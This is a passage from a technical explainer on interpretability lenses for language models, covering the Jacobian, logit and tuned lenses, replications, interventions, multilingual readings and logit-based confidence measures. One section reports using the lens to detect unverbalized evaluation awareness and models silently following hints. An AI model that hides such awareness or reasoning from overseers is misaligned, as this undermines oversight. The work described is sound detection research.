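A ranked list tends to be redundant because related tokens have similar lens vectors. If the rows of the three-token example are used as lens vectors, "Paris" has (2, 0, 0), "Rome" has (1, 1, 0) and "the" has (0, 1, 0). The hidden state (2, 0, 0) has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with these vectors, so "Rome" ranks second even though the hidden state is exactly the "Paris" vector.

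Sparse decomposition avoids this by reconstructing the hidden state from a few lens vectors. Writing u_v for the lens vector of token v, it looks for coefficients a_v that

minimize |h − Σ_v a_v u_v|², with every a_v ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

In the example, it returns only "Paris", with a coefficient of 1. The limit on k is essential because there are more tokens than dimensions, so without the limit one could rebuild almost any vector in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the set of all vectors that k lens vectors can build, and they usually keep k at 25 or below.

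They chose 25 because a median of roughly 25 lens vectors improve the reconstruction more than random directions do in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the number is close to zero. The lens vectors never explain more than 10% of the hidden state's variance beyond what random directions explain. The 25 tokens represent fewer than 25 separate ideas because some are related in meaning. For example, after the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens reading already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In their part of the commentary, Dehaene and Naccache put the number of coherent ideas at about six across all layers.

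### Swapping the word a model reports

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens vectors to change what a model reports. They told it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then to name the item in one word. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer" in a late layer, and the model answered "Soccer". They then exchanged the hidden state's coordinates along two lens vectors. If V is the matrix with the two vectors as columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the steps are

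c = V⁺ h
h' = h + V(swap(c) − c)

where swap(c) exchanges the two entries of c. For perpendicular vectors of length one along the first two axes, this turns (3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5). Everything outside the plane of the two vectors stays as it was. After they swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every position, the model answered "Rugby".

Across fourteen categories, the new word entered the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. The researchers had excluded words already in the top ten, so none started close to the top five. Still, the high rate is unsurprising, because a lens vector is by definition a direction that makes a word more likely.

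They therefore also obtained a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the hidden state just before the model responded when asked about the concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. Sparse decomposition with k = 16 split this vector into a part built from lens vectors, which accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When all changes were scaled to the same size, swapping along the lens part put the new word in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

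The drop from 88% to 59% compares two ways of finding a direction for a word. The drop from 59% to 5%, between two parts of the same concept vector, is more informative because most of what distinguishes the concept inside the model lies in the part that hardly affects the report. When the researchers also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the remaining 5% fell to zero. Some of the contrast is built into the decomposition, though, because it collects the directions that promote related words in one part, which leaves the other part less able to promote them.

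Swaps in which the model never says the exchanged word avoid that problem. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A separate test on 90 prompts used vectors for the unspoken concepts that were found without the lens. The lens part of these vectors changed the answer in 61% of trials, and the remainder changed it in 28%. Holding the lens coordinates fixed reduced the 28% to 6%. The remainder therefore had more influence here than on verbal reports, but most of that influence also passed through the lens directions.

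Gurnee and colleagues conclude from these results that the J-space works like a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a shared store that many specialized processes can use. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, the model can retrieve France's capital, currency or continent from the same representation of France, while fluent speech and simple recall mostly proceed without the J-space. The lens can be useful even if this interpretation is wrong.

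### Replications on other models

Nanda and two of his students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, had an advance draft and tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They fitted the lens on 25 sequences of 128 tokens and made new versions of the six sets of prompts. The results were mixed:

| Task | Outcome on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated, both for reading and for interventions |
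| Typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Poor scores, which Nanda counts as a success because the test allowed only one correct word |
| Multi-hop facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The multi-hop result is a problem for the method because, if the vector for "France" already resembles the one for "Paris", swapping countries changes the capital without any two-step reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this in Sonnet 4.5 and found that swapping the unspoken step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy to show this separation. He thinks the two failures may be due to his own mistakes or to a weaker model. Swaps of verbal reports had a weak but positive effect, and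 the network divided less cleanly into bands of layers.

Nanda says he replicated the paper's core claims and finds its evidence for a store of intermediate results overwhelming. His table of outcomes supports a narrower claim, that the lens works on another family of models but how well depends on the task. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and would use it more to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour than to confirm them.

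His group also found that on ambiguous text, such as a pun or an unexpected line break, the lens often returned Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean" or "this sentence". Subtracting those tokens' lens vectors made Qwen less likely to recognize a pun or keep up a rhyme. This result is preliminary because the prompts were hand-picked, simply removing the vectors had little effect, and the group hasn't ruled out that the subtraction just damages the model.

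Fitting a Jacobian lens doesn't take much compute. Nanda's group fitted one for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a far larger model, on four prompts in about an hour with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, though they didn't check the result very thoroughly.

Informal reproductions cover smaller models. The code project *JLence* rebuilt the method from its description and ran it on a Mac, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion. Three of its checks agree to the last bit, and a fourth, which compares the Jacobian with the measured effect of small changes, shows a discrepancy of 1% to 2%. These checks are good evidence that the calculation is correct, but they don't test whether the decoded words mean what they seem to. The explainer *J-Space* on Hugging Face reproduces a single small example on an open model. The self-described beginner whose logit-lens measurements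 appeared earlier reported a failed replication on GPT-2 small. The cause could be the model's size, the implementation or the method itself.

### Using the lens as a detector

Finding a word in a few striking prompts is easier than deciding, over thousands of prompts, whether some property is present. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict when a model would emit a particular marker, reading the hidden state at the start of the model's turn. It compared Anthropic's readout with a score based on a longer list of words. The figures are areas under the ROC curve, so 0.5 is again guessing:

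| Benchmark | Anthropic's readout | Extended word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Anthropic's readout was barely better than guessing on most of these benchmarks. The longer list did much better with the same lens, so the hidden states contained usable information that the original readout missed. The longer list still failed on Triggers, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which words to put on it.

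A reader describes another test in a comment on the LessWrong version of Nanda's review, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. Nobody seems to have checked it independently. The reader used a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint, and preregistered the analysis. The lens scored 0.746 and a baseline that counts words in the transcript scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the margin the reader had set. On controls with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. If guessing scores 0.5, that interval lies just above chance, although the reader calls the result chance and takes it as evidence against Nanda's expectation of false positives.

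A word's absence from the lens is harder to interpret than its presence. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens while a model generated text about a false statement. They appeared well above the baseline in the original model, but not when a prompt had conditioned the model to accept the statement. This suggests that the prompt changed more than the wording of the answers, but the model may still have represented the statement as false in a way the lens couldn't decode.

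### What the lens can't read

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can return only single tokens. In one of the paper's examples, "blackmail" appeared only as "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method with what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that end just before the word would come, and averaged the model's hidden states at that point. The word's vector is

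t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is that average, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. On 126 multi-hop prompts, the Jacobian lens did well when the unspoken concept was a single token and much worse as it got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

By Stein's lemma, the template vectors would approximate the Jacobian lens if hidden states were Gaussian and nothing else influenced the output. But the template lens sometimes produced the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does, which is some evidence that the difference between derivatives and regression matters in real models.

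A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe what the model is computing, or they could be three unrelated items from the text it has just processed. Some readings make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these reflect noise from the averaging, concepts without a token, or content that people fail to recognize.

The noise in the first third of the network could mean that those layers don't yet contain anything the model could put into words, or that they contain it in a form the averaged Jacobian can't decode. Gurnee and colleagues fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names and tracked the hidden state without using the lens. In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the blend, but from about layer 38, where the lens output becomes readable, it settled near one country or the other. The model's processing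 therefore does change at that depth, though the result doesn't rule out readable content in earlier layers.

Finally, a Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole hidden state. In the example with France, the prompt's own derivative gave "Paris" a score of 9 when the model's actual score was 6, because the neuron doesn't respond until u exceeds 1. Averaging removes most of that error but introduces another, since the average can differ greatly from the prompt's own Jacobian. The lens therefore can't show how strongly a concept will affect the output in a given prompt. Measuring that requires changing the hidden state and running the remaining layers.

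## What lens readings show about how predictions form

Lincroft and colleagues ran a model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At the token "Tower", after layer 20, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied the hidden state from that token into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

It is tempting to conclude that the model works out the country first and then the city. But that conclusion bundles together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

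- "France" is *decodable*: some decoder gives the token a high rank.
- The model *represents* France: the hidden state carries information about the country, and doesn't just happen to lie near the row for "France" in W_U.
- The model *uses* this information: if someone changes it, the output changes in the way the concept predicts.

The lens reading shows only that "France" can be decoded from the hidden state. Copying the whole hidden state is enough to change the answer, but that state contains everything the model has gathered about the tower, perhaps including "Paris". To show that the model uses "France", one would have to replace only that part of the state with "Italy" and see whether the answer becomes "Rome". If the model goes straight from the tower to the city, the answer should stay the same.

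A model may also represent something well but make little use of it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) looked for such a mismatch in how a language model handles demographic identity. In twelve tests at locations fixed in advance, only one causal effect survived correction for multiple testing. That effect involved race and political ideology, the pairing the model represented least faithfully. A wider search over all layers found no effect that survived correction, so this is only weak evidence of a mismatch.

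### Frequent words in the early layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue that models begin by guessing common words and then refine those guesses, a pattern they call "guess-then-refine". They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. On more than 75% of prompts, the top token after Pythia's first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third in the final output. About 80% of those early top tokens were no longer on top at the last layer.

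The logit lens shows the opposite pattern, with most of its top tokens in early layers falling outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's known failure in early layers. That explanation is reasonable, since tens of thousands of tokens are outside the top thousand, so a meaningless reading will usually produce one of them.

However, the tuned lens has a bias of its own that could imitate a guess. Suppose the hidden state after layer 1 contained no information about the next token. The translator could then do no better than return one fixed distribution q for every prompt, and its training loss would favour the average of the model's final outputs:

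E[KL(p_L ‖ q)] is smallest when q = E[p_L]

If a model gives "the" 30% and a different noun 60% on each of four prompts, then on average "the" gets 30% and each noun 15%. A lens that gave this average on every prompt would rank "the" first all four times, although the model's output never does. Frequent tokens would therefore dominate the early readings even if the model had formed no prediction. Gurnee and colleagues traced the tuned lens's early advantage in Sonnet 4.5 to a constant of this kind.

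Gupta and colleagues offer three arguments against a bias in the lens. One is that, in early layers, the average probability the lens gives each token matches the average in the final output, so the lens doesn't inflate common tokens. But a lens that returned the average final output for every input would also match perfectly. Another is that a training bias would appear at every layer, because every translator is trained with the same loss. But a translator needs to fall back on the average only where the hidden state contains little information about the final output, which is most likely in the early layers.

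Their third argument is better. They retrained the lens for Pythia with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. A fixed distribution fitted to that loss would give "the" roughly a thousandth of its former weight, so something else must be keeping it near the top. The cause could be information in the hidden states, or the rows for common words could lie close together in W_U, so that a translator that still favours "a" and "of" also raises "the". Training a translator on hidden states paired with the outputs of *other* prompts could distinguish these explanations, because any preference for common tokens in its readings could only come from the lens.

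The same doubt affects a finding about parts of speech. When the model's final choice is a determiner such as "the", that token first ranks top at about layer 5 in Pythia and Llama 3, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. A lens that returned "the" on every prompt would also match these final choices early, so the finding needs a baseline that subtracts such coincidental matches.

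Frequency explains less about answers that take several tokens. For three-token facts that Pythia recalled correctly, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. This may only be because later tokens are easy to predict from earlier ones, as "York" is after "New". Longer answers took more layers than single-token ones only when the models recalled the fact correctly.

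On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues' tuned lens readings suggested that the models first bring the permitted answers to the top and only later choose among them. Their best evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't need a lens. They took the hidden state at the answer position of a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and copied it into a run on a question with the options A to D. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. From a certain depth on, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, this depth matched the layer at which the lens first showed only permitted answers at the top. The two didn't match in Llama 3, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an option, ranked among the top tokens on the sentiment task. The models therefore do use information about the permitted answers,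 and the lens located the change fairly well.

### Right answers that disappear

Two lines of work describe models that favour the right answer at a middle layer but a wrong one at later layers. This is the reverse of the early-guess account, in which predictions improve layer by layer.

*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) gave models prompts with incorrect worked examples. Decoding the middle layers with the logit lens produced more accurate predictions than the final layers did. The study traced part of this decline to "false induction heads", attention heads that attend to the earlier examples and copy their false information. Switching off five of them closed a significant fraction of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples, without hurting performance on prompts with correct ones. The study compared this with switching off five randomly chosen heads. Belrose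 and colleagues found the same decline with the tuned lens, including in BLOOM-560M, which belongs to a model family on which the logit lens tends to fail. Because both lenses and the ablation agree, the decline very probably occurs in the models and isn't an artifact of the lenses. The middle layers may do better only because the false examples haven't affected them yet, so the decline doesn't show that they "know" the truth and the later layers hide it.

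The evidence from character counting is less complete. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for the next token after prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers over all three numbers.

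Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input, to recover the right count. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers, including on words absent from their training data. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the answer and then suppress it. But the probes could be doing the counting themselves, because a linear probe can add. If a hidden state records separately that "apple" has a "p" in second place and a "p" in third place, the probe can give each record a weight of one and get two, even if the model never added them. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy also fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

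For suppression, the main evidence is the logit lens. Datta and colleagues tracked the gap

Δ_p = P(the model's answer) − P(the right answer)

through the layers, on about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP of the second-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the effect came from the last MLP, at 7.5 points.

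The gap can grow even when the right answer is becoming more likely. Suppose a middle layer gives "1", "2" and "3" a probability of 10% each, and the final output gives "1" 50% and the right answer, "2", 20%. The gap has grown from 0 to 30 percentage points, while the right answer's probability has doubled. On prompts that a model gets wrong, the gap always ends up positive, so readings that start out flat will show "suppression" whatever the middle layers contain. For Qwen, it is plainer to say that the last layers promote "1", which hurts on two thirds of the prompts and helps on the rest.

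The researchers also ran patching experiments, copying hidden states and component outputs from one counting prompt into another. These gave weaker support. Patching one late attention head in Qwen lowered the preference for the right answer by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. The researchers selected prompts on which the model favoured the right answer, so the patching results and the lens averages describe different cases. The direct test would be to remove the last MLP's output on prompts that the model gets wrong and check whether the right count then ranks first. *Overthinking the Truth* ran a similar test by removing attention heads.

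### English and Latin script midway

In 2024 Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 prompts to translate between languages other than English. One prompt, described in *Week 1*, a page from Northeastern University's interpretability course, asks for the Chinese translation of "fleur", the French word for "flower". The logit lens showed English words in the middle layers, which suggests that the model translates through English. The course page lists other possible explanations: W_U might favour English because the training data were mostly English, the result might come from how the tokenizer splits words, or the English forms might be present in the middle layers without the model using them.

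A small example shows how W_U could produce English from a hidden state that contains none. Let the first component stand for the idea of a flower, the second for English and the third for Chinese, with the rows

"flower" = (2.0, 1, 0), "花" = (1.8, 0, 1)

A hidden state of (3, 0, 0) represents the idea of a flower but no language. Without normalization, the logits are 6.0 for "flower" and 5.4 for "花", so the lens returns the English word even though the hidden state does not represent English.

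Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, checked how much the result depends on the decoder. They compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and a geometric probe on the same hidden states, using up to twelve models. The probe fits one cluster of hidden states per language at each layer, then assigns each new hidden state to a cluster. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English the most probability. The tuned lens moved probability to the language of the task. The geometric probe also favoured that language over English, most clearly between half and three quarters of the way through the network.

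None of these methods is neutral. Training pulls the tuned lens towards the language of the final output. The geometric probe learns its clusters from texts in each language, so it tends to recover the language of the prompt. Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is closest to what the models do, because there is no known right answer to compare against. They also didn't test any of the readings by intervening on the models.

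Part of the pattern varies with the model, even under a single method. In translation prompts without English, Llama-2-7B kept a relatively high probability on English words through many layers. The effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, two models with stronger multilingual abilities. It would be odd for the English readings to weaken in this order if the method alone produced them. But the models also have different unembedding matrices, and those of less English-centred models may well be less English-centred themselves.

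*The Latin Substrate* makes a related claim about alphabets. When Llama-2-13B rewrites the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, Latin-letter pieces of the word ("ka", "adu", "va") appear in layers 20 to 40 before the Devanagari ones. The study found such pieces in the last ten layers of all five models it tested. The tokenizer could account for some of this. Llama 3's, for example, cuts Devanagari characters into fragments that are unreadable on their own, so a lens can show a Latin-letter form more easily than a Devanagari one. A useful baseline would count how often the Latin-letter pieces of an unrelated word appear.

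The interventions in *The Latin Substrate* give strong evidence that a few attention heads help control which script Llama-3.1-8B writes, but they don't show whether the model needs the Latin pieces "ka", "adu", "va" on its way to the Devanagari word. *The Latin Substrate* inserted the outputs of five attention heads from a run on Hindi in Devanagari into a run on the same Hindi in Latin letters. This made the model write Devanagari on all 70 test prompts when done at every step, and on 36% when done only at the first. Inserting the outputs of only the top three heads, five random heads or the five lowest-ranked heads never changed the script. Switching off the top ten heads made the model write Latin letters on 20% of Devanagari prompts but never made it write Devanagari on Latin-letter prompts, so Latin looks like the default.

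### A model that reuses its layers

The depth-recurrent Huginn-3.5B could in principle use its repeated passes through the same four blocks to work out a calculation step by step without writing anything down. Lu and colleagues looked for such hidden steps on 100 arithmetic questions and found that the rank of the model's eventual answer rose and fell with every pass. After the fourth block, R4, the rank was at its worst under the logit lens but at its best under the coda lens. The swings show that the blocks produce different kinds of hidden state, but which block seems closest to the answer depends on the lens.

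To avoid the swings, Lu and colleagues followed only R3 with the logit lens and only R4 with the coda lens. They used 67 questions that the model answered correctly, such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model worked in steps, "6" should rise before "7". Instead, both rose quickly in the first few passes, with the answer ahead. On most questions the order reversed at around the sixth pass, and Lu and colleagues don't explain why.

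Their baseline, the token "the", is weak because any digit will outrank it once the model represents the answer as a number. A digit unrelated to the question, such as 4, would be a better baseline because it would show how much of the rise of "6" is related to the calculation. Without that comparison, the readings are poor evidence for or against hidden steps.

Accuracy is more informative here because it doesn't depend on a decoder. On a set of school maths problems, going from 4 passes to 32 raised Huginn's accuracy from 3.1% to 4.9%, and further passes did not improve it. When the model could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% under the same strict scoring, so the extra passes were not a substitute for written steps.

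### How to test a reading

Suppose again that a lens shows "France" in the middle of a run that ends in "Paris". The following checks go from cheap to expensive:

1. Decode the hidden state with a second lens that makes different assumptions. If only the tuned lens shows a token, the translator may have supplied it.
2. Compare the token with a baseline of the same kind: another country, the same token on shuffled prompts, or a lens that ignores the prompt.
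3. Try a prompt with the same answer and a different route to it. "The first name of the hotel heiress Hilton is" also ends in "Paris". If "France" shows up there too, the reading probably comes from the answer and not from a step towards it.
4. Remove the direction for "France" from the hidden state, or swap it for "Italy", and run the remaining layers. Change a random direction by the same amount for comparison.
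5. Write down the expected output beforehand. A damaged model also changes its answer, but only a model that uses the country should change it to "Rome".

The first three checks help show whether the model represents the concept, and the last two help show whether it uses the concept. Gurnee and colleagues' swap of "spider" for "ant" is a test of the last kind.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 29 cases in which Minerva-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, might represent a truth that it leaves unsaid. The logit lens detected the truth in 21 cases, and the Jacobian lens detected it in those 21 and four more. All four disagreements favored the Jacobian lens, but four disagreements are too few to show whether it is more sensitive, since the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The study also gives no false-positive rate for either lens, because a lens returns a rank rather than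 a yes or no.

One can also measure use on a continuous scale. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) starts from the gap between the answer's logit and that of its strongest rival,

s(x) = z_answer − max z_other

then adds a multiple λ of a probe's direction ŵ to the hidden state and records the average change in s. A probe can be very accurate while this change stays near zero. The paper reports that representations become readable before they become causal.

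### A worked case: does a model settle on English first?

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) tested whether a multilingual model settles on English before it settles on either the content or the final language. The main model tested was Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers.

Qian and Scherrer gave a model two prompts to translate the same sentence from different languages. The first asks for a translation from Kashmiri into Chinese, which the model does badly, and ends with "Chinese:". The second asks for a translation from Hindi into English, which the model does well, and ends with "English:". They replaced the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt with the one from the second, one layer at a time.

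If the output turns into English, the new hidden state might have supplied the content, the language or both. They therefore compared four interventions. The table gives the gain in similarity to the correct English translation, on a scale of 0 to 100, for 980 cases in which the first prompt asked for another language and the second for English:

| What goes into the hidden state | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
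|---|---|---|
| State from the same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| State from a different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average over all English-bound runs | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Original state plus the difference between the two averages | 6.7 | 29.4 |

The similarity jumps at layer 16, where a state from the wrong sentence works as well as one from the right sentence. Adding a single fixed direction is also enough, so the hidden state at this layer carries a signal to write English but no measurable information about the sentence. At layer 17, a state from the right sentence works better, with a gain of 36.1 compared with 31.8 for the wrong one.

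When both prompts ask for English, the target language can't change, so any improvement has to come from the content. Again, little changed until layer 17, where a state from the right sentence raised the score by 1.8 and one from a wrong sentence lowered it by 2.4. Multiple-choice reading questions showed a similar pattern. With a state from the same question in a language the model handled well, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With a state from a different question, it stayed at about 26%, close to chance.

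Other target languages took hold later. Between close relatives, such as Swedish and the Nynorsk form of Norwegian, the output began to switch at about layer 24, and in no more than 12% of cases. A separate logit-lens check gave a matching order. The order also held in two other models:

| Model | English takes hold | Content arrives | Related languages separate | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
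| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 | 19 | 28 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 14 | 24 | 32 |

In Llama, the changes were gradual and the right sentence already had a slight advantage at layer 13, so English and content are less clearly separate. The figures for related languages are based on the few outputs that switched.

Qian and Scherrer also tried to find readable parts of these signals with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into a few directions from a large learned list. When they changed the directions associated with each language, Gemma produced English only 0% to 5% of the time, the same as with no change. Inserting whole states or averages had produced English in 76% to 97% of cases, so the model uses an English signal that the autoencoder couldn't isolate. For the related languages, Nynorsk and Swedish, fifty learned directions captured 91% to 95% of the average difference,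 but changing them had no effect beyond noise. The model therefore represents this difference but doesn't seem to use it at that position. Later layers may still get it from other tokens, which Qian and Scherrer didn't change.

There is good evidence that the middle layers of these models can encode an instruction to write English, and that later layers act on it. The evidence that English is the default is weaker, because every hidden state that switched the output to English came from a prompt requesting English output. The only support for a default is indirect, which is that English becomes established in Gemma about eight layers before closely related languages separate. These experiments don't test whether the models translate content into English on the way to another language. One test would be to take a French-to-Chinese run in which the lens shows "flower" and swap that direction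 for "cloud". If the models do translate through English, the output should change from "花" to "云", the Chinese for "cloud". If it stays "花", and the swap was large enough to have an effect elsewhere, the English word is probably a by-product.

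## Confidence in the final logits

Training fits W_U to the last layer's hidden states, so the final logits are the model's own scores and don't depend on a choice of lens. It is less clear how to turn tens of thousands of logits into one number for confidence, or whether any such number predicts that the model is right.

### Five measures of one logit vector

In the three-token example, x = (1.643, 0.548, 0), and the logits are 3.286 for "Paris", 2.191 for "Rome" and 0.548 for "the". With a for the top token and b for the runner-up, the measures are:

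| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | p_a | 0.715 |
| Entropy | −Σ_v p_v ln p_v | 0.724 nats |
| Margin | z_a − z_b | 1.095 |
| Log-sum-exp | ln Σ_v exp(z_v) | 3.622 |
| Boundary distance | (z_a − z_b) ÷ length of (w_a − w_b) | 0.775 |

The margin determines the ratio between the first two probabilities and ignores all other tokens. Log-sum-exp is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so for every token

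ln p_v = z_v − log-sum-exp

For "Paris", the logit minus the log-sum-exp is 3.286 − 3.622 = −0.336, the logarithm of its probability, 0.715. The probabilities therefore determine all the logits up to a single additive constant, the log-sum-exp.

Boundary distance is how far x must move before the two tokens tie. They tie where (w_a − w_b) · x = 0, a flat surface perpendicular to w_a − w_b. The shortest path to that surface runs along w_a − w_b = (1, −1, 0), and each unit of movement along it changes the margin by the vector's length, 1.414. The distance is therefore 1.095/1.414 = 0.775. This calculation requires folding the gain into W_U first, because the coordinates are otherwise arbitrary.

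The nearest point on the boundary is (1.095, 1.095, 0), which has length 1.549. RMSNorm without gain only produces vectors of length 1.732, so the model can't reach that point. It can reach the boundary by rotating x through an angle φ of 26.6°, where sin φ = 0.775/1.732. Because the length of x is fixed, the angle and the distance rank prompts in the same order. A token with a lower logit than the runner-up can have a nearer boundary if its row differs more from w_a, so one has to check every rival.

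### Small margins between similar tokens

The size of a margin can't exceed the length of the row difference times the length of x:

|z_a − z_b| ≤ |w_a − w_b| |x|

Two tokens with nearly the same row therefore have nearly the same logit in every context. Suppose the vocabulary also contained a lower-case "paris" with the row (1.9, 0, 0), 0.1 away from the row for "Paris". For any prompt, the two logits would differ by at most 0.173, so neither token could be more than 1.19 times as probable as the other.

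With this fourth token, the city's total probability rises from 0.715 to 0.822, but it is now split between two spellings. Because of this split, the top probability falls from 0.715 to 0.445, the margin falls from 1.095 to 0.164, and the entropy rises from 0.724 to 1.114 nats, all of which suggest more doubt.

Boundary distance avoids the problem in this case only by luck. The two spellings tie only where the first component of x is zero, which is 1.643 away, about twice as far as the boundary with "Rome". A near-copy with the row (2, 0, 0.1) would tie with "Paris" at the current x, so the boundary distance would be zero. No formula that uses only logits and rows can distinguish a spelling variant from a different answer.

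### A direction for the ambiguity

A choice between tokens that hardly affects the meaning of a sentence can still change what the model writes later. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (Modenbach, 2026) gives an example from chess. A model looking for White's best move began with "Let's analyze the position". Replacing "position" with the second-ranked token, "step", changed the move it recommended from b5 to Nc5.

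Entropy and margin assign such a point a size but no direction. Modenbach combines three vectors to get both: the last hidden state, and the embeddings e_a and e_b of the top two tokens, each scaled by its probability:

A = 4 x ∧ (p_a e_a) ∧ (p_b e_b)

The symbol ∧ denotes the wedge product, which extends the cross product to any number of dimensions. The size of A is proportional to the volume of the slanted box that the three vectors span, and A also records the box's orientation. The factor 4 p_a p_b is 1 when each token has a probability of 50%, 0.68 for "Paris" and "Rome" in the three-token example, and near zero when the model puts almost all the probability on one token.

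The volume depends on more than how close the two tokens are to a tie. If x is a linear combination of the two embeddings, the three vectors lie in one plane and the volume is zero, however evenly the probability is split. This happens in the three-token example if its rows are also used as embeddings, but it is unlikely with thousands of dimensions.

Modenbach collected 4,000 points where swapping the top two tokens changed the recommended move, and trained 737 linear probes on a middle layer for facts such as which piece stands on which square. Modenbach then derived a tiny rotation from A, applied it to the middle layer's hidden state, and compared the resulting shift with the probes' directions. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the shifts formed clusters that matched different parts of the board. One measure of the match also increased with the value of the piece (rank correlation 0.90). Random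 rotations of the same size produced no such clusters, so the clusters result from how the rotation was derived from A.

The correlation with piece value is much less convincing, because it rests on only five kinds of piece. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which Modenbach had held back as a check, the correlation had the opposite sign (−0.90), though Modenbach calls the relationship similar. The shifts also matched probes for pieces on the board no better than they matched other probes, except when comparing only the best match from each group. The work covers only chess and two models, and doesn't test whether A predicts errors better than entropy.

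### Do the measures pick out errors?

*UT-ACA* (2026) tested the margin on tokens from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that a larger model had labelled as correct or uncertain. The margin correctly identified 48% of the uncertain tokens and 61% of the correct ones, an average of 54.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The spread of the ten highest logits had the same average, with 36% and 73%. A detector trained on labelled examples identified 90% and 81%. Its training gave it an advantage in this comparison, but the margin's accuracy is so close to chance that it is of little use by itself.

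Averages over a whole answer contain more information, but much of it is about the question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) computed top log probability, entropy, a logit gap and "self-certainty" (how far the distribution is from uniform) over complete reasoning traces. In all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure, the score for ranking across questions was higher than the score for separating right from wrong answers to the same question, and the difference was statistically clear in 34. The two scores have different targets, so the gap between them isn't exact. Still, it suggests that sampling ten answers to one question and keeping the most confident may work less well than the score across questions implies.

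No measure was best on every benchmark. The logit gap and self-certainty separated answers better on AIME contest mathematics than on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, while entropy and top log probability separated them better on GPQA-Diamond.

### Large logits as evidence

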